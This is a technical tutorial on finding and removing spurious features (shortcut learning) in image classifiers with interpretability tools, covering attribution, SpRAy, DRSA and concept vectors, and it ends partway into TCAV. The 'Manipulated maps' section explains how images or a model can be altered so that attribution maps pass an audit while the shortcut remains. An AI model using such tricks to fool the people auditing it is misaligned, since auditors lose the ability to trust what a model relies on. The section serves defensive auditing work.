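# Using interpretability tools to find and remove spurious features before a model is deployed

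## Why a model can pass its tests by using the wrong feature

Interpretability is the study of how a trained machine-learning model gets from its input to its output. Auditors can use it before a model is deployed to check whether its right answers come from the right part of the input. Many of these models are classifiers, which take an input such as a chest X-ray and return a label such as "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia". Most are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on thousands or millions of adjustable numbers. Developers train a classifier on examples with known labels, adjusting the numbers until its answers match, and then test it on examples they held back. They usually take a high score on this test as evidence enough that the model works.

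A high test score does not always show that a model uses the right feature. Samek and Müller (2019), in *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, describe the case of PASCAL VOC, an image-recognition competition whose photographs were collected automatically from Flickr. Many of the horse photographs carried a copyright watermark, and a winning entry recognised horses partly by the watermark. The test photographs came from the same source and carried the same watermarks, so the entry scored well, and for many years neither the organisers nor the contestants noticed. Researchers call such a model a "Clever Hans" predictor, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic around 1900 but picked up the answers from the questioner's reactions.

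### Spurious features, intended features and shortcuts

A *spurious feature* is a property of the input that predicts the label in the available data but is irrelevant to the task, such as the watermark. The *intended feature* is the property the model is supposed to use, which here is the horse's appearance. A *shortcut* is a model's actual reliance on a spurious feature. The term "shortcut learning" comes from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), which uses it for decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more demanding conditions. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) notes that the literature largely treats "spurious" and "shortcut" as synonyms. An auditor has to distinguish them, because the watermark is in the photographs whether or not a particular model uses it.

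No statistic computed from the data can establish that a feature is spurious, because that depends on the intended task. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann et al., 2024) formally defines a correlation as spurious when it links the label to a feature outside the set that is relevant to the task "in the intended way". A person has to specify that set. In the paper's running example, a collection of bird photographs shows waterbirds mostly over water and landbirds mostly over land. If the task is to classify the birds by their characteristics, the background is spurious. If the task is to classify them by habitat, the background is the intended feature and the plumage is spurious, even though the data are the same. The strength of a correlation doesn't determine whether it is spurious, since even a perfect correlation can be. A feature's simplicity doesn't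 determine this either, because on some datasets the simple feature is the best one to use, as *Overcoming Simplicity Bias in Deep Networks using a Feature Sieve* (2023) points out.

In practice, someone who knows the task decides which features are wrong. *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks on COVID-19 X-Rays* (Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues, 2021) defines a confounding feature as one "a person would clearly rule out".

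A feature can be spurious even if the model still works when the data change, so testing the model on different data doesn't fully replace a person's judgment. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) includes an example. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest tube, so X-rays of collapsed lungs often show tubes, and a network may learn to detect the tube. Because the treatment is common practice, this rule could work at many hospitals. It would still be of little use in an emergency department, where doctors need to find collapsed lungs that haven't been treated yet.

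### Two hospitals and a thousand scans

In a hypothetical example, a developer has 1,000 chest scans, 500 from sick patients and 500 from healthy ones. Hospital A supplied 98% of the scans from sick patients, and hospital B supplied 98% of those from healthy patients. Each hospital puts its own tag in the corner of its scans. The lesion is the intended feature and the hospital is the spurious one.

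A *group* is the set of examples that share one label and one value of the spurious feature, so two labels and two hospitals give four groups. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) groups the bird photographs in the same way. The table compares two classifiers. The first uses only the tag and predicts "sick" whenever the scan comes from hospital A. The second uses only the lesion and is right 95% of the time in every group.

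| | Scans | Accuracy of the tag reader | Accuracy of the lesion reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sick, hospital A | 490 | 100% | 95% |
| Sick, hospital B | 10 | 0% | 95% |
| Healthy, hospital A | 10 | 0% | 95% |
| Healthy, hospital B | 490 | 100% | 95% |
| **Ordinary accuracy** | 1,000 | **98%** | **95%** |
| **Average group accuracy** | | **50%** | **95%** |
| **Worst-group accuracy** | | **0%** | **95%** |

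Write $n_g$ for the number of scans in group $g$, $n$ for the total, $a_g$ for the share of the group that the classifier gets right, and $G$ for the number of groups. The three summary rows are then

$$\text{ordinary accuracy} = \sum_g \frac{n_g}{n}\,a_g, \qquad \text{average group accuracy} = \frac{1}{G}\sum_g a_g, \qquad \text{worst-group accuracy} = \min_g a_g .$$

For the tag reader, the first formula gives 0.49 + 0 + 0 + 0.49 = 0.98, the second gives (1 + 0 + 0 + 1)/4 = 0.5, and the third gives 0. The results differ only because the formulas weight the groups differently. Ordinary accuracy weights each group by its size, and the two groups in which the tag indicates the wrong label make up only 2% of the scans. A developer who chooses by ordinary accuracy will pick the tag reader because it scores three points higher.

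The tag reader's ordinary accuracy always equals the share of patients who fit the pattern, so it falls on *shifted data*, meaning data that weaken, break or reverse the link between the spurious feature and the label. It falls to 50% if both hospitals send sick and healthy patients in equal numbers, and to 2% if the hospitals swap roles. The lesion reader's accuracy stays at 95% throughout.

An ordinary test uses data with the same coincidence as the training data, not shifted data. The developer shuffles the 1,000 scans and holds back, say, 200. Shuffling is good practice because it makes the held-back scans resemble the training scans, but that resemblance includes the coincidence. On average, four of the 200 scans will have a tag that suggests the wrong diagnosis. A model that reads only the tag gets those four wrong, and they look like the ordinary mistakes of a good model. About one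 shuffle in ten will leave no sick patients from hospital B in the test set. A larger test set from the same two hospitals would only measure the model's 98% accuracy more precisely. Geirhos and colleagues built a toy version of the problem, in which a network sorts pictures of stars and moons that always appear in particular corners. Their network had learned location, but shape and the number of white pixels would also have sorted both the training and the test pictures correctly, so a score on those pictures could not be used to tell which rule it had learned.

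Data from real hospitals show a similar pattern to the invented example. Zech and colleagues pooled X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital, where 34.2% showed pneumonia, with X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), where 1.2% did. They measured performance by the area under the curve, the chance that a model scores a random sick patient above a random healthy one. Ranking patients by hospital alone gave 0.861. A network trained on the pooled images scored 0.931 on pooled test data but 0.815 at a third hospital system, in Indiana.

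To isolate the cause, the team then resampled the training data, varying only how the pneumonia cases were split between the two hospitals. When both hospitals had the same pneumonia rate, the network scored 0.739 on the pooled internal test and 0.732 on the external test in Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the internal score rose to 0.899 and the Indiana score fell to 0.641. Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, so its scores are rough, but a developer who saw only the internal score would have thought the model was improving while its performance in Indiana was getting worse.

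### Why networks take the easier feature

The model learns to read the tag partly because the tag is the better predictor in the available data. This cannot be the only reason, because networks also use an easily learned feature when it predicts no better than a harder one, and sometimes when it predicts worse.

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, showed this with composite images. Each had a handwritten digit on top and a photograph of a vehicle below, with zeros always paired with cars and ones with trucks. Either half was enough, or nearly enough, to predict the label. A network that saw only the vehicles reached 95.4% accuracy. Four standard image networks trained on the composites reached 100% accuracy, and all four used only the digit. Shuffling the vehicles among the images hardly changed these networks' outputs, while shuffling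 the digits made the outputs unrelated to the label.

The team also built synthetic data in which the simple feature predicted the class correctly only 95% of the time, while several complex features always did. They measured simplicity by how few straight pieces a boundary needs to separate the two classes. Small networks still relied on the simple feature and reached only about 95% accuracy on test data, although the same networks reached 100% once the simple feature was removed. Researchers call this tendency to rely on simple features *simplicity bias*.

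How easily a model learns a feature depends on more than the shape of the decision boundary. Hermann and colleagues separate a feature's predictivity, how reliably it indicates the label, from its availability, how easily a model can extract it. In one test they drew a circle and a square in each image and let the colour of each shape predict the label. A standard image network relied on the circle's colour when the circle was larger, even where the square's colour predicted the label more reliably. Linear models showed little of this bias, but adding one nonlinear layer introduced it, and extra depth made it stronger. A background that fills most of a photograph has the same advantage over the animal in front of it.

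Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, give the trade-off a formula. They treat learning as the search for the shortest description of the training labels. A rule $p$ has a total cost of

$$L(p) + N \cdot D(p),$$

where $L(p)$ is the number of bits it takes to write the rule down, $N$ is the number of training examples, and $D(p)$ is the average number of extra bits per label that the rule's imperfect predictions cost. Suppose that in the two-hospital data a very good reading of the lesion were right 99.5% of the time, against 98% for the tag. The better rule would save about 0.096 bits per label, or 96 bits over 1,000 scans. A learner of this kind would switch to the lesion only if a lesion detector took fewer than 96 additional bits to describe, which is next to nothing for a rule about the texture of lung tissue. With 100,000 scans the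 allowance would be 9,600 bits.

More data can therefore stop a model from relying on a simple shortcut. But the same formula implies that, given enough examples, a model also benefits from learning complicated cues tied to particular data sources, such as the fine texture that one scanner leaves in an image. Marty and colleagues found both transitions in networks trained on coloured digits with small added watermarks. An auditor who checks only the simplest features can miss a complicated shortcut.

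It is less certain that these findings apply to ordinary data. Shah and colleagues describe the broader application of their results as a conjecture. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) explain why the evidence relies on artificial images. There was no general and rigorous definition of a "feature", so researchers built data in which the features were obvious. *Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks* (2023) reports a milder pattern when the simple feature marks only some subgroups of the data. The networks did not discard the complex features, which kept some of their predictive power. This is encouraging for repair, because a network that has learned the lesion as well as the tag may not need training from scratch.

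### When simpler remedies are enough

Interpretability tools take work to use, and their results need interpretation. Whether an auditor can do without them depends on how many counterexamples are available, meaning scans in which the spurious feature points to the wrong label.

With *group labels for everything*, every scan has its hospital recorded and every group contains a fair number of scans. The auditor can split the test results by hospital and label to find the worst-group accuracy. The developer can rebalance the data or use Sagawa and colleagues' group distributionally robust optimisation, which trains the model to minimise the loss on the worst-performing group instead of the average loss. Nobody needs to look inside the network to deal with the hospital feature.

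But the labels cover only what somebody thought to record. Zech and colleagues found that a network could tell Mount Sinai's inpatient scans from its emergency scans without error. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the archive stored one department's images with the colours inverted. The researchers discovered this only by looking through images by hand.

More often there are a few counterexamples, like the twenty in the invented data. Slicing still works if the hospital is recorded, but it gives weak evidence. If the test set has two sick patients from hospital B and the model misclassifies both, that doesn't rule out, at the usual 5% level, a model that gets 78% of such patients right. Estimating the group's accuracy to within ten percentage points takes about a hundred sick patients. If hospital B can find that many, the simplest remedy is to collect their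 scans.

Having a few counterexamples in the training data does not stop a model from relying on a shortcut. According to *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), a network can easily overfit them, memorising the exceptions while still using the shortcut for everything else. In the bird data of Sagawa and colleagues, 56 of the 4,795 training images showed waterbirds on land. Ordinary training brought every group to near-perfect accuracy on the training images, but the worst group reached only 60% on new ones. Measuring accuracy by group on the training data therefore won't reveal the shortcut. The 2026 study adds that group labels are rarely available in practice, so even an auditor who has counterexamples may be unable to identify them.

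If the data contains no counterexamples, two of the four groups are empty. The developer can't measure accuracy on those groups or reweight their examples, and a model that only reads the tag scores 100%. The developer could in principle collect counterexamples, but would first have to suspect that the model relies on the hospital to know which scans to look for.

Data from a new source can help reveal a shortcut even when nobody suspects a particular feature. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave and colleagues found that their COVID-19 classifiers lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from other hospitals. A drop that large is good evidence of a shortcut, but it doesn't identify the feature, and there is no drop if the new source happens to have the same spurious correlation. DeGrave and colleagues argue that metadata on patients,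 hospitals and image processing should be routinely reported so that experts can predict likely shortcuts.

Interpretability is therefore worth the effort when nobody has identified the spurious feature, when the records needed to split the test data by that feature are missing, or when the data contain too few counterexamples for a reliable measurement.

### Activations, gradients and directions

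The tools in the following sections work with three quantities. A network processes an image in layers. The image enters as a list of numbers, one or more for each pixel. Each layer computes a new list from the previous one, and the final layer produces a score for each label. The numbers in between are the *activations*. They differ from image to image, whereas the network's weights, which are adjusted during training, stay fixed once training ends.

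A *gradient* measures how sensitive the score $s$ for "sick" is to each pixel. Brightening one pixel very slightly changes $s$ by some small amount, and the ratio of the change in $s$ to the change in brightness is the derivative of $s$ with respect to that pixel. The gradient is the list of these derivatives for all pixels. An auditor can also compute it for activations. Large values at the corner tag suggest that the score depends on the tag, but a gradient describes only tiny changes to one scan and may be a poor guide to what would happen if the tag disappeared.

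A layer with 512 activations represents each scan as a point in a 512-dimensional space, and a *direction* in that space can stand for a property of the scan. For example, if a layer has two activations, and scans average (5, 2) at hospital A and (1, 2) at hospital B, the arrow from B to A is (4, 0), so the averages differ only in the first activation. In real networks the arrow usually involves many activations, so no single one represents the hospital. To measure how far a scan lies along a direction $v$, the auditor multiplies its activations $h$ by $v$ entry by entry and adds up the products, written $h \cdot v$. If $v$ points from B to A, doing the same with the gradient, $\nabla_h s \cdot v$, gives the rate at which the score $s$ for "sick" rises as the activations move toward hospital A.

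The source hospital may be easy to identify from a network's activations even when the network's pneumonia score does not depend on it. In that case, an auditor who assumes the model uses this information will report a shortcut that the model does not have. Zech and colleagues trained a network to identify the source hospital, and it was right for more than 99.9% of the scans from Mount Sinai and the NIH. This showed that a shortcut was possible. The evidence that pneumonia classifiers used it came from the experiment with altered pneumonia rates.

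An audit therefore begins by searching for candidate features and then tests whether the model relies on each one. Steinmann and colleagues put detection before repair because many repair methods require the developer to specify the shortcut. The developer then removes the shortcut by changing either the model's activations or its weights. The last step is to check the repair, which is difficult because the only test set available is often the one that failed to reveal the shortcut. Removal may also be incomplete. In the X-rays that Zech and colleagues examined, a metal token in the corner identified the hospital, but so did an average of 36 of the 49 regions into which they divided each image, so painting over the token would have left most of the identifying information in place.

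## Searching for candidates with feature attribution

An auditor who has no spurious feature in mind can begin by finding which parts of an image raise the model's score. *Feature attribution* gives each part of the input a number for its contribution to the output. Software usually displays these numbers as a heatmap, or saliency map, which colours the image by contribution. If the map of a chest scan is brightest at the corner tag, the tag becomes a candidate spurious feature.

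### How the methods compute a score

*Gradient times input* is the cheapest method. It multiplies the value $x_i$ of each pixel by the derivative of the score $f$ with respect to that pixel:

$$R_i = x_i\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}.$$

Gradient-based attribution computes an attribution for every pixel with one forward and one backward pass through the network. But it can miss a feature once the model's output score has levelled off, because the gradient there is close to zero.

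*Integrated gradients* deals with this by measuring the gradient at many points on the way from a *baseline* to the image. The baseline $x'$ is a reference input, often an all-black image. The attribution for pixel $i$ is

$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)\,d\alpha .$$

As $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1, the input changes steadily from the baseline into the image. The integral averages the pixel's gradient along this path, and the factor in front multiplies the average by how far the pixel moved. The attributions add up to the change in output:

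$$\sum_i \text{IG}_i = f(x) - f(x').$$

An auditor can therefore treat each number as a share of the score. The software approximates the integral with a sum over a few dozen or more steps and computes a gradient at each one.

*Layer-wise relevance propagation* (LRP) starts from the output score and divides it among the neurons of the layer below, then repeats this layer by layer until it reaches the pixels. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, give the basic rule as

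$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}}\,R_j ,$$

where $R_j$ is the relevance of neuron $j$ and $z_{ij}$ is the amount that neuron $i$ in the layer below contributed to it. If a neuron has relevance 4 and received three quarters of its input from one neuron and a quarter from another, those two get 3 and 1. The total stays the same at every layer, so the pixel scores again add up to the output. When positive and negative contributions nearly cancel, the denominator comes close to zero and the shares become huge. Practitioners therefore use variants that add a small constant to the denominator or treat positive and negative contributions separately, and the auditor has to choose a variant for each layer.

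*Occlusion* needs no access to the network's internals. The auditor covers one part of the image, runs the model again and records how much the score drops. Anders, Weber and colleagues (2020), in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, note that methods that treat the model as a black box take longer to run and give approximate results. Occlusion needs a new run for every part of the image, and the auditor must decide what to cover each part with, because a grey square may change the score simply because the model has never seen one.

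### A model with two features

Suppose a model computes

$$f = 3\cdot\text{tag} + 1\cdot\text{lesion},$$

where each feature is 1 if present and 0 if absent, and the model reports "sick" when $f$ is above 2. The tag is hospital A's. With a baseline of zero, all four methods give the same attributions.

| Scan | Score | Tag's share | Lesion's share | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag and lesion | 4 | 3 | 1 | sick |
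| Tag, no lesion | 3 | 3 | 0 | sick |
| Lesion, no tag | 1 | 0 | 1 | healthy |

When a scan has both the tag and the lesion, the tag gets 3 of the 4 points and the shortcut is obvious. When the same model reads a scan with only the lesion, the tag gets no points and the map looks sound, even though the model missed this patient's illness. The missing tag caused the mistake, but an auditor investigating it will see only the lesion highlighted on the map, because a zero baseline gives a missing feature no score.

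Using an average scan as the baseline can help. If half of all scans carry the tag and half show a lesion, the average scan has 0.5 for each. In the scan with only the lesion, the tag then scores 3 × (0 − 0.5) = −1.5 and the lesion scores +0.5, so the absence of the tag appears as evidence against "sick". To see this, the auditor has to display negative scores and make sense of a strongly coloured patch in an empty corner.

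It is safer to look at scans that contain the spurious feature, but the auditor doesn't yet know what the feature is, so the practical approach is to sample images from every label and every known source, including some that the model classifies correctly and confidently. Training images are better than test images because they are more likely to contain whatever the model learned the shortcut from. If a fifth of the images in a class contain the feature, ten chosen at random will all lack it about 11% of the time. If 1% contain it, the auditor needs to view maps for about 300 images to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, and still has to recognise it.

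The methods no longer give the same scores when features are redundant. Suppose hospital A prints its tag in two corners, and one tag is enough to add the full 3 points. On a scan with both tags, dimming either one slightly changes nothing, so gradient times input gives both tags zero. Covering one leaves the other in place, so occlusion also gives each zero. Integrated gradients starts from a scan with neither tag and gives each tag 1.5 points. Real data can have this redundancy, since Zech and colleagues found that most regions of an X-ray identified the hospital. An auditor who uses occlusion should therefore also cover several regions at once.

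In *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces*, Chormai, Herrmann and colleagues (2022) compared the methods on networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They removed small patches from each photograph, starting with the patch that the method scored highest, and measured how quickly the network's output fell. Lower numbers mean a faster fall and a more accurate map. On VGG16, a widely used image network, a random order scored 8.32, gradient times input 7.08, integrated gradients 6.18 and LRP 5.78. Shapley value sampling, which averages a patch's effect over many random combinations of other patches, scored best at 4.91, but it was so slow that the team ran it on only a tenth of the photographs. On the newer network NFNet-F0, gradient times input, which an auditor might pick for its speed, was only slightly better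 than a random order, at 5.16 against 5.42.

In the same experiment, one LRP setting for NFNet-F0 scored 3.54 and another 3.64, and the team used the second because its maps were less noisy. The difference in scores is small, but less noisy maps are not necessarily more accurate.

### Whether the map depends on the model

An edge detector would outline the lungs on every scan, and a doctor could mistake the outline for evidence that the model uses the lungs. Adebayo and colleagues proposed a test for this problem in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They replace a network's trained weights with random ones, all at once, from the top layer down, or in a single layer, and compare the maps before and after. The weights hold what the network learned, so a map that hardly changes cannot help debug the model. In the two-feature model, replacing the weights 3 and 1 with 0.2 and −1.1 changes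 the attributions by the same amounts, as it should. A companion test compares a network trained on correct labels with one trained on shuffled labels. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) later applied it to networks that locate objects.

Some common methods do badly on these tests. In *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019), LRP maps still showed the outline of a bird after the researchers had randomised several blocks of layers. A gradient-times-input map still showed a handwritten 3 when the network had learned from random labels. This is partly because gradient times input multiplies each pixel's gradient by its value, so black pixels, which have value zero, always score zero. Only the digit's pixels can get a nonzero score, whatever the weights are. The study's modified versions of both methods removed most of the outline.

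Defenders of attribution dispute how much these failures mean. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that randomising a model's weights changed the maps from all the tested methods that leave gradients unmodified. For integrated gradients on an Inception image network, the rank correlation between old and new maps fell close to zero as soon as the researchers randomised the last layer. The two maps can still show the same outline, because the ranking of pixels inside it can change completely. An auditor who runs the test should therefore compute a correlation as well as look at the maps.

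*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the test's result depends on the images. The researchers built images that each contained a digit and a shape, then trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. The maps highlighted the object that determined the label and looked different from those of a random network. Guided backpropagation, which modifies the gradients as they pass back through the network, passed this version of the test, as did ordinary backpropagation. This design is closer to an auditor's problem than a photograph of one bird is, because either object could affect the answer and the researchers know which one should determine each network's answer.

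These results come mostly from older networks. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied the weight test to a newer one, HiT, an image model built on the transformer architecture that most current language models also use. HiT's maps changed substantially when the researchers randomised its weights. But they had designed HiT to be interpretable and tested only that model, so the result can't be generalised to ordinary transformers. None of these experiments involved a current large language model.

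Passing the test is a minimum requirement. It shows that the map depends on the model's weights, but a person using the map can still miss a shortcut. Researchers measure this separately with planted shortcuts.

### Sorting thousands of maps into a few strategies

Nobody can study a map for every image in a large dataset, so Lapuschkin and colleagues developed *spectral relevance analysis* (SpRAy), which groups similar maps. A person can then look at a few examples from each group and decide whether the model's strategy makes sense.

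The analysis takes one class at a time. It computes an LRP map for every image in the class and shrinks each map to a grid of, for example, 20 by 20 cells. It then links each map to the maps most similar to it, using about $\log n$ neighbours for $n$ images. Let $W$ be the matrix with 1 for each linked pair and 0 otherwise, and let $D$ be the diagonal matrix of the number of links each map has. The number of zero eigenvalues of $L = D - W$ equals the number of groups with no links between them. For example, four maps linked as two separate pairs give the eigenvalues 0, 0, 2 and 2, with one zero for each pair. Groups in real data usually have a few links between them, so the analyst looks for several eigenvalues near zero followed by a jump. Lapuschkin and colleagues used a version of $L$ that adjusts for the number of links, so they could compare classes of different sizes and decide which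 to examine first.

Their best-known example is the Clever Hans case from PASCAL VOC, the horse classifier that relied on a copyright tag. They compared two models on the competition's 2007 data, which has 9,963 photographs and 20 kinds of object. The first was a Fisher vector classifier, an older type of model that summarises the local patterns in an image and applies a linear rule to the summary. The second was a neural network pretrained on ImageNet. Across all 20 classes, the network had a much higher mean average precision, 72.12% against 59.99%. On horses, the network scored 81.60% and the Fisher vector model 80.45%, so the test scores gave no reason to suspect a problem with how the Fisher vector model classified horses.

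The network's maps highlighted the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector model's maps were brightest in the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse photographs had a copyright tag. SpRAy sorted the Fisher vector model's maps into four groups. One contained horses with riders, another contained the hurdles used in show jumping, and the other two contained the tag, one in upright photographs and one in wide ones. Running the same analysis on the photographs themselves produced only one group. The tag covers too few pixels to make two photographs similar, but it dominates the maps because the model relies on it.

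The team confirmed the finding by editing photographs. When they removed the tag from a picture of a horse, the Fisher vector model no longer recognised the horse. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow, the model labelled the car a horse. Removing the tag hardly changed the neural network's output. This check is stronger evidence than the maps because it changes the suspected feature and measures the model's response.

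The case is weaker as evidence that SpRAy can discover unknown shortcuts, because Lapuschkin and colleagues acknowledge that manual inspection of maps had revealed the tag before they ran SpRAy. Bach, Montavon and colleagues (2015), in *Analyzing Classifiers*, had also used LRP on both kinds of model to look for flaws in the same dataset.

A less famous result from the same study is better evidence. The neural network needed square images, so the developers had padded each photograph by repeating its border pixels. Aeroplane photographs often have plain sky at the edges, so their padding was often smooth and blue. SpRAy found a group of aeroplane maps that were bright along the top and bottom borders, which the researchers had missed when they examined maps for all 20 classes by hand. They then tried other kinds of padding, and each lowered the aeroplane score on average, with random noise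 lowering it most. Adding plain strips of a suitable colour to photographs without aeroplanes raised the score. The developers' preprocessing had created this shortcut, so nobody could have found it by studying the original photographs.

Attribution also helped the team avoid a false alarm. The neural network recognised horses better in photographs with hurdles, so the scores alone would have suggested that it relied on hurdles. But the attribution maps highlighted the horses and the riders' knees. A horse photographed from the front in mid-jump appears tall and narrow, and the network happened to do well on horses in that position.

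SpRAy still needs a person to look at the groups and recognise a bad strategy. Anders and colleagues say the original procedure also requires considerable manual analysis on datasets the size of ImageNet, which has hundreds of classes and more than a million images, and they extend it to automate more of the search. SpRAy compares maps cell by cell, so it separates copies of the same feature that appear in different places, as it did with the tags in upright and wide photographs. A tag that could appear anywhere might not form a clear group.

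### Separating strategies inside the network

Chormai and colleagues look for groups in the activations instead. Their method, *disentangled relevant subspace analysis* (DRSA), divides the activations of one layer into a small number of subspaces, each a set of directions, and gives each subspace its own map. If $a$ is the list of activations, $c$ is a list measuring how the output responds to each of them, and $U_k$ is the matrix that picks out subspace $k$, then the subspace's contribution to the score is

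$$R_k = (U_k^\top a)\cdot(U_k^\top c).$$

The contributions of all the subspaces add up to the relevance of the whole layer. The method searches for subspaces that have very high relevance on some images, while keeping total relevance reasonably balanced across the subspaces.

Including $c$ keeps the search focused on what the model uses. Suppose a layer has two activations, $a = (2, 1)$, and the output's sensitivity to them is $c = (0, 3)$. A method that looked only at the activations would choose the first because it is larger, even though it contributes 2 × 0 = 0 to the output and the second contributes 1 × 3 = 3. DRSA would likewise ignore information about the hospital that is present in the activations but has no effect on the diagnosis.

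The team tested the method on a shortcut in VGG16. Many ImageNet photographs labelled "carton" have a watermark in Chinese characters across the middle, and an earlier SpRAy analysis had found that VGG16 used it to recognise cartons. The photographs often also have a date or web address in the lower right corner, but the network is unlikely to use these because the usual preprocessing crops the corners. The researchers took activations from 500 training photographs and searched for four subspaces. The map of the fourth subspace highlighted the watermark.

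They then labelled 100 other carton photographs by hand, 42 of which had the watermark, and ranked them by the relevance of the fourth subspace. This ranking separated watermarked photographs from clean ones with an area under the ROC curve (AUROC) of 0.909, compared with 0.842 for the best of four SpRAy groups.

This result is promising for DRSA, but the comparison has limits. With only 100 photographs, each figure has a standard error of roughly 0.03 to 0.04, so the gap is not conclusive. The team replaced SpRAy's spectral clustering with k-means, a simpler method, and fixed the number of groups at four. They also knew about the watermark beforehand and could pick the subspace that matched it. The AUROC measures how well a chosen subspace finds watermarked photographs, not how often an auditor who didn't know about the watermark would notice it. However, the watermark usually appears in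 the same place, which should suit SpRAy, and the researchers expect DRSA to have a larger advantage when a feature moves around.

They confirmed the shortcut by pasting watermarks onto a quarter of the photographs in four classes that VGG16 often confuses with cartons, such as crates and envelopes. The network's accuracy on the five classes fell from about 82% to 76%. Subtracting the fourth subspace's excess contribution from the carton score recovered 3.6 percentage points. Retraining the last layer on photographs with added watermarks recovered 4.8 points, but the team had to create those photographs.

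### Features that have no location

A map of pixels represents blur, a colour cast and overall brightness badly, because they don't occupy a particular part of the image as a tag or a watermark does. Suppose a scan has 10,000 pixels, and its overall brightness adds 3 points to the score while a lesion of 100 pixels adds 1. The map spreads the 3 points evenly, giving each pixel 0.0003, and gives each lesion pixel another 0.01. Each lesion pixel therefore appears about 34 times as bright on the map as a pixel elsewhere, although the lesion supplies only a quarter of the score.

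Adding up the attributions by region would reveal the problem, because the area outside the lesion receives 2.97 of the 4 points, but it wouldn't identify brightness as the cause. Averaging by region would hide the problem again. Lapuschkin and colleagues measure a model's use of background by dividing the average positive relevance per pixel outside the object by the average inside it. That ratio showed the Fisher vector model's reliance on context, but here it would be about 0.03, and the model would seem to barely use the background.

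An object's size causes a different difficulty, because the map highlights a lesion whether the model judges it by texture, as it should, or by size. Chormai and colleagues recognise the general limitation that a standard map doesn't show why a pixel matters. They mention methods that convert the image into frequencies before assigning scores, which could suit blur because blurring removes fine detail and leaves coarse detail. DRSA may also help when colour or size has its own directions in the activations, but the watermark experiment didn't test this. An auditor who suspects such a feature can test for it directly with a set of blurred or tinted images.

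### Manipulated maps

Someone who wants a model to pass an audit can tamper with the maps, for example by altering the images. Chormai and colleagues made changes too small to see to 50 photographs of Tibetan terriers. VGG16's output stayed nearly the same, but each LRP map now resembled the map of an unrelated photograph. The manipulation exploits sharp bends in the network's function, where the gradient changes quickly. Defenders can therefore smooth the function when they compute the maps, which earlier research found makes the maps harder to manipulate.

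Chormai and colleagues also tried limiting the map to the one direction in the activations most relevant to the class. The resulting maps were closer to the originals than to the false targets. The protection weakened as they included more directions, and they tested only one class in one layer of one network. But altered images are a small threat to auditors who choose the images themselves.

An altered model is more serious, because the auditor usually gets the model from its developer. Anders and colleagues cite research showing that a developer can change a model so that its maps become arbitrary while its predictions stay the same. The two-feature model illustrates how this can happen. Suppose hospital A's scanner also leaves a faint pattern over the lungs, and in every available scan the pattern is present exactly when the tag is. The developer adds 3 × (pattern − tag) to the score.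 This term is zero on every scan, so no prediction changes, but the score is now

$$f = 3\cdot\text{pattern} + 1\cdot\text{lesion}.$$

The attribution map gives the tag zero and places all 4 points inside the lungs, where a doctor would expect them, even though the model relies on the hospital.

The same thing can happen without any intention to deceive. Some repair methods penalise a model during training when its maps highlight a forbidden region, such as the corner of a scan. The model can avoid the penalty by using another trace of the hospital, or by changing its maps without changing what it uses, so Anders and colleagues warn that such penalties don't guarantee a repair. Editing the scan is a better check than looking at the map, but the auditor has to edit the right feature. Painting over the tag would leave the altered model's score at 4, because the pattern over the lungs would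 remain.

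## Searching for candidates with concepts

A heatmap doesn't show why a region matters, so auditors also use concept methods. These methods score *concepts*, which are properties a person can name, such as "striped" or "carries hospital A's tag".

### Concept vectors and TCAV

A *concept vector* is a direction in a model's activations that represents a concept. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) start from two sets of images, one showing the concept and one chosen at random. The auditor runs both sets through the model, records the activations of one layer, and fits a linear classifier to tell the sets apart. The classifier's weights, one per activation, form the concept vector $v$, which points from images without the concept toward images with it. The images don't have to come from the training data, and in one test 30 images per concept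 from a search engine were enough.

The auditor then measures whether moving an input's activations along $v$ would raise the score $s$ for a class:

$$S(x) = \nabla_h s(x)\cdot v .$$

*Testing with concept activation vectors* (TCAV) summarises these values for a whole class. If $X_k$ is the set of inputs with label $k$, then

$$\text{TCAV} = \frac{|\{x \in X_k : S(x) > 0\}|}{|X_k|},$$

which is the share of the class whose score rises along the concept's direction. Suppose a layer has two activations and the vector for the hospital tag is (0.8, 0.6). Five sick scans have the gradients (2, −1), (1, 1), (−1, 1), (0.5, 0) and (0, 2). The values of $S$ are 1.0, 1.4, −0.2, 0.4 and 1.2. Four of the five are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.8.

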